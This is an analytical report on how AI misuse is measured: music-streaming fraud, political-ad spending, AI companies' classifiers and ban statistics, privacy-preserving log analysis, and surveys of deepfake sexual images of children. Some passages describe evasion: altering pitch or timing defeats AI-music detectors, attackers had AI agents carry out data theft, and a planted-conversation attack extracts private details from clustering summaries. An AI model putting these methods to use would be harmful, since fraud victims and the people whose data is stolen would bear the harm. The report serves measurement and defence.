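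Another service couldn't assume that Deezer's 85% applies to it, because the figure partly reflects Deezer's own policies. Deezer keeps AI tracks out of its recommendations, so they presumably get far fewer honest plays. If 85 of every 100 plays are fake, and recommending the tracks raised the honest plays from 15 to 60, the fraudulent share would fall to 59% with the same amount of fraud. AI tracks have many potential honest listeners, since *Deezer-Ipsos Survey* (Wendel, 2026) reports internal Deezer data showing that 57% of people have fully AI-generated music in their playlists, although 74% of streaming users think they have none. Later figures may also not be comparable with those for 2025, because Deezer decided in July 2026 to start deleting AI tracks used for fraud, according to *AI music has surpassed 50% of new music uploads* (Deezer, 2026).

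Musicians lose money only to the fake plays that Deezer misses, because it excludes the ones it catches from royalty payments. In a hypothetical royalty pool of €100 million where every stream earns the same, the 2.55% of streams that Deezer catches as fake plays of AI tracks would be worth €2.55 million. If Deezer caught 90% of such plays, the rest would cost musicians about €280,000. If it caught only half, the rest would cost them €2.55 million. Deezer's announcements give error rates for its AI detector but not for its fraud detector, so the actual loss is unknown.

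The same announcements cite a much larger number, €4 billion, from a study by the consultancy PMP Strategy and CISAC, an international body for authors' societies. This is a forecast of the revenue creators could lose to AI by 2028, not a measure of fraud.

### How the music detector works and what it misses

Deezer's tool looks for inaudible traces that AI models leave in the sound. Dugelay, Barand and colleagues (2026) explain in *Improved Robustness in AI-Generated Music Detection* that most music generators first produce a compressed version of a track and then expand it into full audio. The expansion leaves these traces as small peaks of energy at predictable frequencies. The frequencies depend on the model's design, not on the song or the training data, so music from the same model carries the same pattern. A detector published by Deezer researchers averages a track's frequencies over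 time, subtracts the smooth background to leave only the peaks, and gives the result to a simple classifier.

Deezer reports that its own system misses about 2 in 1,000 AI-generated tracks and wrongly flags fewer than 1 in 10,000 human ones. The published method did much worse in an outside test. Liu, Meerza and colleagues (2026), in *MUSEBENCH*, retrained it on their own collection of music and tested it on ten-second excerpts:

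| Music tested | Result |
|---|---|
| Human music that an AI model had remixed | Missed 37% |
| AI-generated music converted to MP3 | Missed 12% |
| AI-generated music with altered pitch or timing | Missed 94% |
| Human music from an unfamiliar archive | Wrongly flagged about 6% |

Deezer's live system may well be better, since it has had more development and could analyse more than ten seconds of each track. But the failure on altered music follows from how the method works. Speeding up a song moves the peaks to higher frequencies, so they no longer match the pattern the classifier learned. Deezer researchers Afchar, Meseguer-Brocal and Hennequin (2025) reported 99.8% accuracy in *AI-Generated Music Detection and its Challenges*, but warned that altered audio and unfamiliar generators could defeat a detector. Dugelay and colleagues, two of whom work at Deezer, have since built a version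 that slides the expected pattern up and down the frequency scale until it fits. It remains almost perfect when someone changes a track's speed.

If Deezer fails to detect that a track is AI-made, it can still catch the track's fake plays, because it looks for them on all kinds of music. Those plays would then count towards the 8% but not towards AI's part of it. Fraudsters have more reason than hobbyists to disguise their AI tracks, so AI's true share of the fraud could be higher than a third. Deezer also doesn't usually tag songs made with some help from AI, and any fake plays of those songs would add to the undercount.

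Asking uploaders to declare their use of AI would not solve this. Spotify lets artists state how they used AI in their work (Fortune, 2026), but someone committing fraud has little reason to be honest.

### Spending on AI-generated political ads

Deck (2026), citing the journalism institute Poynter, reports that political campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads in the 2026 US midterms. This was more than 3,000 times as much as in the 2024 election. The ratio is so large mainly because the 2024 figure was small, less than about $62,000.

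Campaigns paid the $187 million to have the ads shown, and most of it presumably went to television companies and websites, so it is neither a tool-side payment nor a harm-side payment. Generating a video clip might cost a few dollars, and a voter who believes a false ad doesn't lose any money.

The Wesleyan Media Project, an academic group that tracks political advertising, has made a similar count and published its method. Its staff follow news reports about AI ads, search for ads with AI disclaimers, and check ads for AI-generated visuals. The tracking firm AdImpact estimates the spending on each ad. The October figures in this table come from Greenwood (2026), *Political Advertisers Have Spent At Least $137 Million on AI-Generated Ads*, and the others from Wesleyan Media Project (2026), *Majority of Ads and Spending Are Pro-Republican*.

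| Date | AI ads identified | Spending |
|---|---|---|
| May 2026 | 33 | about $20 million |
| September 2026 | 164 | just under $80 million |
| October 2026 | 220 | at least $137 million |

The project warns that it undercounts the use of AI, which is often hard to recognise. But its total could easily overstate deception, because it includes the full cost of showing any ad generated or enhanced with AI. If a candidate spends $2 million on an ad with one AI-generated shot of a factory, the whole $2 million counts, just as it would if the ad showed an opponent making an invented confession.

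An AI disclaimer doesn't show whether an ad is harmless or deceptive. In September, 69% of the ads on the project's list had no disclaimer, and they accounted for 78% of the spending. Rogelberg (2026) reports in *Political campaigns have poured $137 million on AI-made ads* that by October more than 70% of AI campaign videos had none. No federal law requires a disclaimer, so the ad with the factory could legally omit one in many places. The fake confession could include one in small print that few viewers notice.

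Some deceptive ads cost very little to distribute. PolitiFact describes AI ads by Citizens for Sanity that targeted James Talarico, a Senate candidate in Texas. In late June, most of them were still on the group's X profile, where posting is free. On Facebook, they had appeared about 1.4 million times. At an assumed price of $15 per thousand appearances, those appearances would cost $21,000, or about 0.01% of the $187 million.

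Researchers could estimate spending on deceptive AI ads by watching all 220 ads and adding up the amounts spent on those that show a real person saying or doing something they didn't. Two people could probably do this in a few days. Finding out whether the ads misled anyone would still require surveys or experiments.

### When payment records measure misuse well

Payment records are most useful when the loss is itself a payment, the record-keeper can test the content for AI, and it sees all the relevant transactions. Deezer comes close to meeting all three conditions. The losses are royalties, the company has every song to test, and it can calculate shares from all the plays on its service rather than only from reported cases. A bank sees the money but rarely the fake video or voice, and the victim's bank and the scammer's bank each have only part of the record. Political ads can be checked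 for AI, but the spending on them isn't a loss.

Insurers and online shops may be in a similar position to Deezer. An insurer that pays for a dented car after seeing a photograph has the picture and the payment in one file, as does a shop that refunds a customer who sends a picture of a broken vase. Either company could run an AI detector on a year's photographs and add up what it paid on the flagged claims.

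That total would include some honest claims, because a customer might use an AI tool to brighten a photograph of real damage. The company would need separate evidence of fraud, which it could get, for example, by inspecting the car or requiring the customer to return the vase. It would also see only its own part of a larger scheme. A gang that sent the same picture to ten shops would look like ten unrelated customers unless the shops compared their records.

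## Estimating misuse from AI companies' own logs

Unlike a bank's records, an AI company's logs contain a scammer's requests and the model's answers, but they rarely show whether the target paid. The company can search all of its conversations, so its logs are the best source for counting misuse, but outsiders learn only what it publishes.

### From a conversation to a published figure

To measure how much of its traffic is misuse, a company would draw a random sample of conversations, classify each one, have people review the flagged ones, link accounts that share an operator, and publish the result. In practice, companies mainly try to stop abuse, so they search where they expect to find it, ban the accounts, and publish the most interesting cases.

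Software does most of the classifying. Anthropic's *EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report* (2026) describes classifiers that are versions of Claude, prompted or trained to detect specific types of violation during a conversation. OpenAI's *Transparency & content moderation* (2026) also lists blocklists, user reports and human review.

Reviewers then have to work out what a flagged user was trying to do. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) places a meaningful share of the threat activity it finds in a "gray zone" of requests that could be innocent or part of a crime, such as translating a text or building a website. One group of Korean-language accounts asked for help converting Chrome extensions to Safari and setting up a VPN. OpenAI banned the group partly because its activity overlapped with published research on attacks against South Korean diplomatic missions. Someone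 who read a random sample of these conversations one at a time would probably have classed many as ordinary programming.

Companies can detect some misuse only by linking accounts. *Clio* (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024) describes how Anthropic found many accounts asking Claude for search-engine keywords on the same topic. No single conversation broke the rules, but the accounts belonged to a coordinated network, and Anthropic removed them. An estimate of misuse could count this case as no abusive conversations, many abusive accounts or perhaps one abusive operator, depending on the unit.

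A company can link accounts only on its own service. OpenAI reports that an influence operation Anthropic exposed in 2025 was linked to an actor that OpenAI had disrupted in 2024. Adding the two companies' totals would count that actor twice. An offender who splits work among three companies' models could also look minor to each company.

### Correcting for the classifier's mistakes

Sensitivity is the share of true cases that a classifier flags, and specificity is the share of innocent cases it leaves unflagged. The flagged share of all conversations combines correct flags and false alarms:

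flagged share = prevalence × sensitivity + (1 − prevalence) × (1 − specificity)

Solving this for prevalence gives the correction:

true prevalence = (flagged share + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Suppose a company has 10 million conversations, of which 1,000 are misuse, and a classifier with a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 99.9%. The classifier flags 800 of the 1,000 true cases. It also flags 0.1% of the 9,999,000 innocent conversations, which is 9,999. Only 7% of the 10,799 flags are correct. If the company published the number of flags as the amount of misuse, its figure would be almost 11 times the true number.

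The correction recovers the true figure if the error rates are exactly right:

(0.0010799 + 0.999 − 1) / (0.8 + 0.999 − 1) = 0.0001

This is 1 in 10,000, or 1,000 conversations. But the estimate is extremely sensitive to the assumed specificity:

| Assumed specificity | Estimated number of misuse conversations |
|---|---|
| 99.91% | 2,251 |
| 99.90% | 1,000 |
| 99.89% | −252 |

With an assumed specificity of 99.89%, the company would expect 11,000 false alarms. It has only 10,799 flags in total, so the formula gives a negative number.

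Few companies could measure specificity that precisely. If a company tested the classifier on 100,000 conversations it knew were innocent, it would expect about 100 false alarms, give or take 20 by chance. The specificity could then be from 99.88% to 99.92%, and the estimate of misuse from −1,500 to 3,500.

Reviewing a random sample of the flags works much better. If reviewers read 1,000 of the 10,799 flags, they should find about 74 real cases, give or take 16. Scaling this up to all flags and dividing by the sensitivity of 80% gives an estimate of 780 to 1,220 misuse conversations. The company no longer needs to know the specificity, because the reviewers have removed the false alarms. But the reviewers need to judge each case correctly, which is hard for borderline cases.

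Sensitivity is still hard to estimate because nobody reviews the conversations that the classifier missed. The same 800 correct flags imply 1,000 cases of misuse if the classifier catches 80% of them, but 2,000 if it catches 40%. Sensitivity also depends on the type of misuse. Tamkin and colleagues found that Anthropic's classifiers flagged 60% of conversations in a group about writing an "uncensored" violent and sexual novel and 31% in a group of unconstrained role-play. The classifiers often missed translations of sexually explicit text, and their false alarms included requests for help with CVs and the combat statistics of Dungeons & Dragons characters. The comparison treated another model's judgment as the truth, so it could not reveal misuse that both the classifiers and that model missed.

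Test results may not apply to live traffic either. *Measuring Risk, Not Harm* (2026), which proposes a way to detect psychological risks in chatbots' answers, warns that a classifier's calibration depends on the mix of conversations and may change after deployment. A classifier can also stop covering some of the traffic without anyone noticing. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary on the company's document, mentions an eleven-month classifier gap that Anthropic had previously overlooked. A similar gap in a scam classifier would reduce the number of flags even if the number of scams stayed the same.

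Rare problems are hard to measure because even a small false positive rate can produce as many flags as there are real cases. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) estimated how often conversations with Claude could distort users' beliefs or decisions. This isn't misuse, since the person at risk is the user, but the measurement problem is the same. Of 1.5 million conversations, fewer than 1 in 1,000 showed severe potential for distorting beliefs. A classifier with 99.9% specificity would flag about 1 in 1,000 even if there were no true cases, so a study like this needs a false positive rate well below 0.1%.

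The EU may make such error rates easier to find. According to *VLOP dashboard*, a tool that combines filings from the largest online platforms, reports for the second half of 2025 include the precision and recall of automated detection. Precision is the share of flags that are right, and recall is the same as sensitivity. With both, an analyst can estimate the number of true cases by multiplying the number of flags by precision and dividing by recall. Anthropic and OpenAI also file reports using the European Commission's templates, although Anthropic's covers only some aspects of Claude.ai. An average across every kind of violation would still be a poor guide to scams, because a tool that recognises known abuse images has very different error rates from one that looks for fraud.

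### OpenAI's comparison of scam checks and scams

OpenAI's *Scam operations* (2025) estimates that people use ChatGPT to identify scams "up to three times more often" than others use it for scams. It also states that people use ChatGPT to identify and avoid scams "millions of times a month". OpenAI doesn't give the number of scam uses, but the two statements imply a minimum for it.

This minimum is an inference, not a figure from OpenAI. "Millions" means at least 2 million, and three is the highest ratio in the estimate, so there must be at least 2 million ÷ 3, or about 670,000, scam uses a month. A lower ratio would mean more of them. If both statements use the same unit, scam uses therefore number at least in the high hundreds of thousands a month. (Read literally, "three times more often" means four times as often, which would lower the minimum to 500,000.)

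How many scammers this implies depends on what OpenAI counts as a use. If it counts messages, a few operations could account for the total. The fake dating apps on Anthropic's service, for instance, generated 2.36 million messages in two weeks. If it counts accounts, 670,000 would suggest either a huge number of scammers or operators who each have a very large number of accounts.

The ratio probably makes ChatGPT look better than it should, because scam checks are easier to detect than scam uses. Someone checking a text message asks whether it is a scam, while a scammer may only ask for a friendly message to be translated into Spanish. OpenAI found that most of scammers' interactions with ChatGPT were simple tasks like translation. Suppose a classifier recognises 90% of scam checks but only 30% of scam uses. If there are 1 million of each, it finds 900,000 checks and 300,000 scam uses, which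 gives a ratio of three to one instead of one to one.

False alarms would push the ratio the other way, and they could be just as large. Sharma and colleagues cite a figure of more than 800 million weekly ChatGPT users. If each had one conversation a week, there would be about 3.5 billion a month, and a scam classifier with a specificity of 99.9% would wrongly flag about 3.5 million of them, five times the minimum number of scam uses. OpenAI may have used a far more specific classifier or extrapolated from conversations that people reviewed, but it does not explain its method alongside the estimate.

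The ratio also depends on what counts as a scam use. OpenAI banned a scam centre, probably in Myanmar, that used ChatGPT to arrange schedules, assign desks and dormitory places, and manage its accounts. An analyst could reasonably count this office work as support for fraud, or count only the messages meant for victims. Including the office work would increase the number of scam uses and lower the ratio.

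The ratio also doesn't compare harm prevented with harm done. A scammer can send one translated message to thousands of people, while checking whether a message is a scam protects at most a few. Some people who check would have ignored the message anyway, since they were already suspicious enough to ask.

### The 832 banned accounts

On 3 June 2026, Anthropic's *What we learned mapping a year's worth of AI-enabled cyber threats* (2026) described 832 accounts the company had banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. Of these, 560 (67.3%) had used AI to prepare attacks, for example by writing malware. The next day, Jengar's *67% of Banned Accounts Used AI for Cyberattacks, Says Anthropic* (2026) presented this figure as a share of the accounts Anthropic had banned for policy violations.

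That reading uses the wrong denominator. Anthropic had banned all 832 accounts for cyber misuse, and 67% of them had used AI to prepare attacks. In the second half of 2025 alone, Anthropic banned 1.45 million accounts for all reasons. If 67% of those had prepared cyberattacks, as the headline implies, there would be about 970,000 such accounts, but the analysis identifies 560 in a whole year.

The 832 accounts are not a random sample of cyber bans either. Guru, Moix and Klein (2026), in *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, the longer version of the analysis, say they chose accounts with enough detail to map onto MITRE ATT&CK, a standard catalogue of attackers' techniques. Someone banned after getting Claude to write one phishing email would leave little to map. About 80% of the chosen accounts had used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent for long technical tasks. The sample could therefore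 contain a larger share of malware writers than cyber bans as a whole.

Selection also makes the trend hard to interpret. Guru and colleagues gave each account a risk score from 0 to 100, and the share with at least medium risk rose from 33% in the first six months to 56% in the second. They acknowledge that better detection may have contributed. A change in which accounts the team documented could also raise the share. For example, suppose the team documented 132 accounts with at least medium risk and 268 with low risk in the first six months, then 132 and 104 in the second. The share would rise from 33% to 56% even though the number of riskier accounts stayed the same.

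The score is the sum of points for the actor's threat profile, the model's contribution and the observed or potential impact, so an account can score highly without having a known victim. Guru and colleagues chose to add the parts because multiplying them would give a score of zero to someone who had built working malware but not yet used it. Adding them makes sense for deciding which accounts need attention, but the total doesn't measure harm, so a higher average score doesn't mean larger losses.

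The shorter post is also more definite than the longer one about how attackers' behaviour changed. It says their use of AI "shifted" from getting into networks towards activity inside them, whereas Guru and colleagues call the change subtle and note that the most common techniques stayed about as common as before.

The analysis is most useful for its minimum counts, which hold even if the 832 accounts are not representative. At least 560 accounts used Claude to develop malware during the year, and at least 54 used it for lateral movement (moving between computers inside a network the attacker has already entered).

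### What case studies can show

Anthropic warns that the cases in its September 2026 report "aren't typical misuse" but the most notable and novel it has identified. Such cases can show that a type of attack is possible and how it works, but not how common it is.

A suspected affiliate of ShinyHunters, a group known for data theft and extortion, broke into a software provider and took data belonging to roughly 200 of its customers. AI agents did nearly all of the work. Multiplying those 200 organisations by the 832 accounts in the June analysis would treat one large case as typical, the same mistake as generalising from Hong Kong's large romance scam.

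Some of these cases come much closer to measuring harm than logs of a scammer's translations do. If an attacker has Claude run commands inside a victim's network, the log may contain the network's replies and the stolen files. That is presumably how Anthropic could report that a Russian-speaking espionage group took more than 300,000 national identity records from a government authority in North Africa. In other cases the only evidence is what the attackers claimed, such as one group's statement that it could control electric-car chargers in people's homes. In OpenAI's cases from 2025, the evidence usually ends with a piece of code or a message, and OpenAI notes in one of them that it could not verify any activity outside its service.

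A lack of cases is weak evidence that misuse is rare. Apart from one distillation case, Anthropic found no misuse of its most powerful models, Fable and Mythos, and cites their safeguards as one reason harmful cyber use is difficult. Anthropic would have got the same result if offenders preferred cheaper models or if it had failed to recognise what they were doing.

The number of cases a company reports also depends on how many investigators it employs and how long each case takes them. OpenAI reported on more than 40 networks between February 2024 and October 2025, or about two a month. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) adds more, including a fake dating agency that targeted young men in Indonesia. If the monthly rate doubled, there might be twice as many scam networks or twice as many investigators.

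### Why bans rose eightfold in six months

Anthropic publishes the number of accounts it bans in each half-year. Its *System Trust and Reporting* (2026) gives 11.4 million for January to June 2026, almost eight times as many as in the previous half-year. The 2024 figures in this table come from *Platform Security* (2025), those for early 2025 from *System Trust and Reporting* (2025), and those for late 2025 from the next edition of that report.

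| Period | Accounts banned | Appeals | Appeals per 1,000 bans |
|---|---|---|---|
| July–December 2024 | 1.1 million | 36,000 | 33 |
| January–June 2025 | 690,000 | 35,000 | 51 |
| July–December 2025 | 1.45 million | 52,000 | 36 |
| January–June 2026 | 11.4 million | 398,000 | 35 |

Misuse is unlikely to have fallen by 37% in early 2025 and then risen sixteenfold within a year, so changes in enforcement probably explain at least part of these swings. Suppose 1,000 scammers use a service and the company bans 200 of them every six months. If it buys a better detector and bans 600, bans triple even though the number of active scammers falls.

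Many bans have nothing to do with harm to others. Anthropic's *Safeguards Warnings and Appeals* lists opening an account from an unsupported location and violating the terms of service among the reasons for a ban. A student who signs up from a country where Claude isn't available could therefore add as much to the ban count as an extortionist.

One offender can also account for many bans. OpenAI observes that scammers very often respond to a ban by trying to start again. If an operator opens 5,000 accounts and the company closes them all within an hour, that adds 5,000 bans even if no one has used the accounts. As a company gets faster at closing such accounts, each ban represents less misuse on average.

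Some bans are mistakes. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic overturned 42,000 bans after 398,000 appeals, or 11%, compared with 1,700 out of 52,000, or 3%, in the previous half-year. The 2026 figures give a rough range for the number of wrongful bans, from 42,000 if every wrongly banned user appealed to about 1.2 million (11% of all 11.4 million bans) if users who didn't appeal were innocent as often as those who did. The true number is probably in between, because innocent users have more reason to appeal than offenders, but many will open an account elsewhere instead. The range assumes that Anthropic judges appeals correctly.

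A single technical fault can cause many wrongful suspensions at once. Pulsetic's *Some users may experience issues accessing OpenAI accounts* (2026), a copy of an OpenAI status notice, records an incident on 5 June in which OpenAI restored access for users it had wrongly suspended. If a company counts suspensions when it makes them, its total may still include those it later reverses.

Comparing companies is even harder because they count different things. OpenAI's *2025 EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report Cover Letter* says that OpenAI counts warnings in the same category as suspensions and may record several actions for one piece of content. If OpenAI removes a shared chatbot and terminates its maker's account, it counts two actions, whereas Anthropic's total would include one ban. OpenAI cautions that the data may not be comparable across services or reporting periods.

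### Analysing conversations without reading them

Privacy is a serious obstacle to better estimates, since reviewers may have to read about someone's illness or divorce to check whether a flag was right. Anthropic's main solution is Clio, which it now calls Anthropic Insights. A model reads each conversation and writes a short answer to a question such as "what task is the user working on?", leaving out personal details. The software converts each answer to a list of numbers that represents its meaning, groups similar answers into clusters, and drops clusters with too few users or conversations. Another model writes a title and summary for each remaining cluster, and a final check removes any that contain private information.

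Tamkin and colleagues tested the tool on 19,476 artificial conversations with known topics, and it assigned 94% to the right category. Processing 100,000 conversations cost about $49. At that rate, the 10 million conversations in the earlier example would cost less than $5,000, so cost is not much of a barrier.

The tool is much less suited to measuring rare misuse. If 1 in 10,000 conversations is misuse, a sample of 250,000 contains about 25. With a minimum of 50 conversations per cluster, those 25 would be dropped or grouped with other conversations in a larger cluster. Anthropic's safety staff can avoid this problem because they run the tool without the minimum and can trace the results back to accounts, but outside researchers can't.

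Anthropic's *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026) describes a pilot in which three outside groups used the tool. Teams from Stanford, Oxford and METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, each studied about 250,000 conversations from April and May 2026. They looked at how people work with Claude and feel while using it, and at how much time it saves programmers, but none set out to measure misuse.

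Some clusters still showed people breaking the rules. Anthropic gave the researchers most of these, but withheld descriptions of how users had got around its safeguards. In each study, it redacted or removed clusters covering between 3% and 4.3% of conversations. This is far more than 1 in 10,000, so a researcher counting misuse from the released clusters could easily have missed most of the relevant ones.

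Adding up the clusters that sound harmful would also give a bad estimate. Anthropic's *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026) explains that the tool can "assume the worst", partly because its instructions slightly favour clusters that clearly describe harmful behaviour. For example, it may label legal guidance "uncredentialed legal advice". If a researcher asks what was wrong with each conversation and doesn't allow "nothing" as an answer, the model will report a fault in every one. Anthropic advises against using these clusters for precise claims about prevalence and recommends classifiers with fixed categories instead.

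The pilot also left out business and API customers, so it would have missed a scam operation that connected its own software to Claude. The sample of Claude Code users, like OpenRouter's data, included only people who had agreed to share their data. The tool assigns each conversation to one cluster, although Anthropic estimates that roughly 10% of Claude.ai conversations cover several topics. A long conversation about cooking that includes one fake investment pitch might well be grouped under cooking.

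Researchers disagree about how well the tool protects privacy. In *CLIOPATRA*, Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz (2026) attacked a copy of the system by adding conversations designed to join a target's cluster and make the summary reveal the target's illness. They extracted the medical history from up to 65% of artificial target conversations. Anthropic considers such an attack impractical on the real service because an outsider would not know when a study was sampling conversations, and the planted ones would have to be randomly selected from a very large volume of traffic. Annamalai and colleagues reply that a researcher in the programme, or someone the researcher knows, could have the details an outsider lacks. A group at Imperial College London spent two weeks trying to identify users from the pilot's published data and failed.

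Anthropic plans to raise the minimum number of users per cluster substantially. That should make individuals harder to identify, but it will also hide more of the rare misuse. If the minimum rose to 500 conversations, an activity would have to make up 0.2% of a 250,000-conversation sample to appear. For misuse, it would be better to publish a few counts from fixed categories, with their error rates, and leave out the descriptions.

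### What companies gain from publishing, and access for outsiders

Companies have several reasons to keep usage data private. Tamkin and colleagues mention that publishing it could reveal information about a company's customers to competitors. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (2025) adds that detailed logs can contain evidence of bias, leaked private information or manipulative answers, which companies don't want to make public.

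Companies can have incentives to report more misuse as well as less. A company that publishes many bans or a dramatic espionage case shows that it is vigilant, and may support a policy it favours. A company that reports that people use its product to check for scams more often than to run them makes the product look beneficial. Each statement can be true even if the company's choice of what to publish is misleading overall. An independent estimate would need someone outside the company to choose the question and the sample.

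*Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* proposes different levels of access to AI companies' data, modelled on the rules for financial trading data. Companies would provide event logs with mathematical privacy protection, records of how their systems operated, and details of each model version. Verified academics could study limited samples, accredited auditors could see more under confidentiality agreements, and regulators could demand what they needed. The paper compares this to the suspicious activity reports that banks must file. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) also lists system logs among the records that auditors of AI companies might examine.

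Technology can solve part of the confidentiality problem. *Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems with Privacy-Enhancing Technologies* (2025) describes deployments of OpenMined's software, which lets researchers get answers from data they can't see. But the company that owned the system in each deployment could refuse any question. The paper suggests legislation as a fallback for important research that companies would rather decline. Anthropic's agreements in the pilot let researchers publish unflattering results, but Anthropic chose the three groups and made the final decision on which data to share.

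EU law already requires some online services to give researchers effective access to public data, and eucrim's *Overview of the Latest Developments Under the Digital Services Act* reports that the European Commission found X had broken this rule. The rule would help little with chatbot logs, because conversations with a chatbot are mostly private. It also applies only to services with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, and Anthropic reported that Claude was well below that threshold as of October 2025.

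An outside auditor could make vendor estimates much more useful without reading many real conversations. The auditor could open test accounts, hold 1,000 artificial conversations based on known scams, and measure sensitivity directly as the share the company flagged. Half of these conversations should contain scam requests that look innocuous, such as translations, or the test would overstate sensitivity. The auditor could then review 1,000 random flags to see how many were correct, and check how the company had grouped accounts into operators. With those results and the total number of flags, anyone could correct the company's estimate for missed misuse and false flags.

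## Surveying victims and offenders

Researchers don't need a company's permission to ask people what has happened to them. In a probability survey, everyone in the population has a known chance of selection, so the share of respondents who report an experience estimates the share of the population who have had it. Payment trails, bills and logs lack a known denominator for calculating that share. A nudify site's records might show how many photographs customers uploaded, but not what fraction of a country's teenagers appear in them.

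Surveys also reach victims who never complained. UNICEF Innocenti's *Through Children's Eyes* (2026), from the research office of the UN children's agency, covers online sexual abuse of 12- to 17-year-olds in 21 countries. Police, social workers and helplines heard of fewer than 1% of cases, and in more than 4 in 10 the child told nobody. In *Prevalence and Impacts of Image-Based Sexual Abuse Victimization*, Umbach, Henry and Beard (2025) surveyed more than 16,000 adults in ten countries and found that 30.9% of the victims had told no one. When so few cases reach the authorities, a rise in the reporting rate from 0.5% to 1% would double the official count even if the amount of abuse stayed the same.

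### From one in fifty to one in five

UNICEF Innocenti has the newest figures on AI-generated sexual images and the best sample. In 2024 and 2025, its household surveys in nine countries each covered about 1,000 internet users aged 12 to 17. The children rated how often in the past year "someone used Artificial Intelligence to create fake sexual images or videos of me", and every answer except "never" counted as a yes. The share of yes answers ranged from 0.4% in Montenegro to 4.3% in North Macedonia and averaged 2%, which scales up to 1.1 million children.

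Each yes has a large effect on that total. In Pakistan, about 12 children, or 1.2% of the sample, answered yes and represent 280,000 children, so one more yes would have added about 23,000. For a simple random sample, the 95% interval would be about 0.5% to 1.9%, or 120,000 to 440,000 children. The true uncertainty is probably larger, because household surveys usually pick several homes in the same neighbourhood, and neighbours resemble each other.

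An earlier UNICEF statement, *Deepfake abuse is abuse* (2026), gives a total of at least 1.2 million children across 11 countries. The later total is lower because it covers only nine countries, so it isn't evidence of a decline. The statement also gives a rate of 1 in 25 "in some countries", which matches the two highest rates in the later data and is twice the average.

Other surveys give much higher figures. Thorn, an American nonprofit that builds technology against child sexual abuse, reports in *Deepfake Nudes & Young People* (2025) that 6% of young people said someone had made deepfake nudes of them. *Redes que atrapan* (Burriel, 2025), a study for Save the Children in Spain, found that 20% of respondents said someone had shared AI-made nudes of them before they turned 18.

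| Survey | Respondents | Experience and period | Yes |
|---|---|---|---|
| UNICEF Innocenti, nine countries, 2024–2025 | About 9,000 internet users aged 12–17, from household samples | Someone made AI sexual images of them, past year | 2% on average |
| Thorn, US, autumn 2024 | 1,200 people aged 13–20, online | Someone made deepfake nudes of them, ever | 6% |
| Burriel, Spain, spring 2025 | 1,008 people aged 18–21, online | Someone shared AI nudes of them, before age 18 | 20% |

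The period covered could account for the gap between the first two. If 2% of children become victims each year, and they are different children every time, then after three years the share who have ever been victims is:

1 − 0.98³ = 5.9%

This figure is close to Thorn's 6%, although the countries differ. Reaching 20% at the same yearly rate would take 11 years, which is longer than deepfake tools have existed.

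### Problems with the Spanish figure

The Spanish answers also conflict with each other. Someone has to make an image before anyone can share it, yet only 16.3% of respondents said someone had created AI nudes of them, while 20.0% said someone had shared them. At least 37 people must have reported sharing but not creation. Some may have taken "created" to mean that they knew who had made the image. Still, 37 is nearly twice the number of victims in an average UNICEF Innocenti sample of 1,000.

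The ages make the figure even less plausible, because the 21-year-olds in the sample turned 18 in 2021 or 2022, before most people had access to AI image generators.

Burriel notes that the sample is not statistically representative. Women made up 77% of it, but this hardly matters, because about 21% of women and 18% of men reported the experience. An equal mix would give 19.5%. A more serious possibility is that victims were keener than others to take part. Florêncio and Herley (2016), in *Sex, Lies and Cyber-crime Surveys*, a critique by two Microsoft researchers, show how strongly this can affect rare experiences:

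estimated rate ≈ true rate × (victims' response rate ÷ non-victims' response rate)

If victims were five times as likely as non-victims to respond, a true rate of just under 5% would appear as 20%. The rate is inflated by a little less than five times because 5% is not very rare. There is no evidence that this happened in Spain, but a larger sample recruited in the same way would not reveal it if it had.

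The publicity left out these doubts. In its English press release, Save the Children (2025) attributes the experience to "one in 5 young people in Spain". Lakatos and Indicator then cited the survey in their study of nudify websites and added that even a small fraction of such rates would mean hundreds of thousands of teenage victims worldwide. That conclusion is probably right, but UNICEF Innocenti's figure of 1.1 million is much better evidence for it.

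### Knowing a victim and being one

Thorn announced its American results under the headline *1 in 8 Teens Know Someone Targeted by Deepfake Nudes* (2025). About half as many teens said they had been targeted themselves. "Know someone" questions are useful when people are reluctant to talk about themselves, but the answers depend on how many friends people have and how much those friends tell them.

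A rough calculation shows how the two figures can be consistent. If 6% of young people are victims and 23% of victims tell their offline friends, as in Thorn's small sample of 82 victims, then about 1.4% of a person's friends would be victims who had told them. Someone with ten such friends would have a 13% chance of knowing a victim, which is the figure for Thorn's whole sample. With 30 friends, the chance would be 34% for the same number of victims. One notorious case at a school could have a larger effect, because a thousand pupils might all truthfully say that they know the same victim.

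The more loosely a survey question is worded, the less useful the result is as a count of victims. Thorn's *1 in 10 minors say peers have used AI to generate nudes* (2024) is based on a survey of 1,040 children aged 9 to 17. According to Thorn's later report, 11% believed their friends or classmates had done this, and another 10% preferred not to answer. In a survey by the online safety organisation Internet Matters, teenage boys were twice as likely as girls to report "experience with a nude deepfake". That phrase could include seeing or making one, so the result doesn't show that boys are the main victims.

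Umbach and colleagues describe the same problem in research on real intimate images. Earlier estimates of the proportion of people whose images had been shared without their consent ranged from 1.1% to 28.5%. Some researchers asked about "posting", others about "sending", and some only about images online. Many also recruited whoever was convenient, such as university students.

Recruitment can also make survey results too low. Thorn reached 13- to 17-year-olds through their parents or other caregivers, who had to consent. A teenager who has hidden an image from their parents may not want to disclose it in a survey those parents know about, even if the survey is anonymous.

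### Images the victim never sees

Thorn asked respondents to answer "to the best of your knowledge", since someone can make a fake nude from a public photograph and keep it. The victim usually finds out only if the maker shares the image, threatens to share it, or boasts about it. If one victim in four finds out, a reported rate of 2% would mean a true rate of 8%. A survey of victims can't measure the fraction who find out, because victims who don't know answer no, as non-victims do.

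Even a victim who has the picture may not know how someone made it. A young woman in Montenegro told UNICEF Innocenti's interviewers that someone using a fake Instagram profile had sent her a photo with her head on another person's body. The sender could have made it with AI or ordinary editing software. UNICEF Innocenti's question is about AI, so she would have had to guess. Thorn's question uses the word "technology", so victims don't have to guess, but their answers can include images made with older methods. Some people who admitted in Thorn's survey to making deepfake nudes named Photoshop and Canva among their tools.

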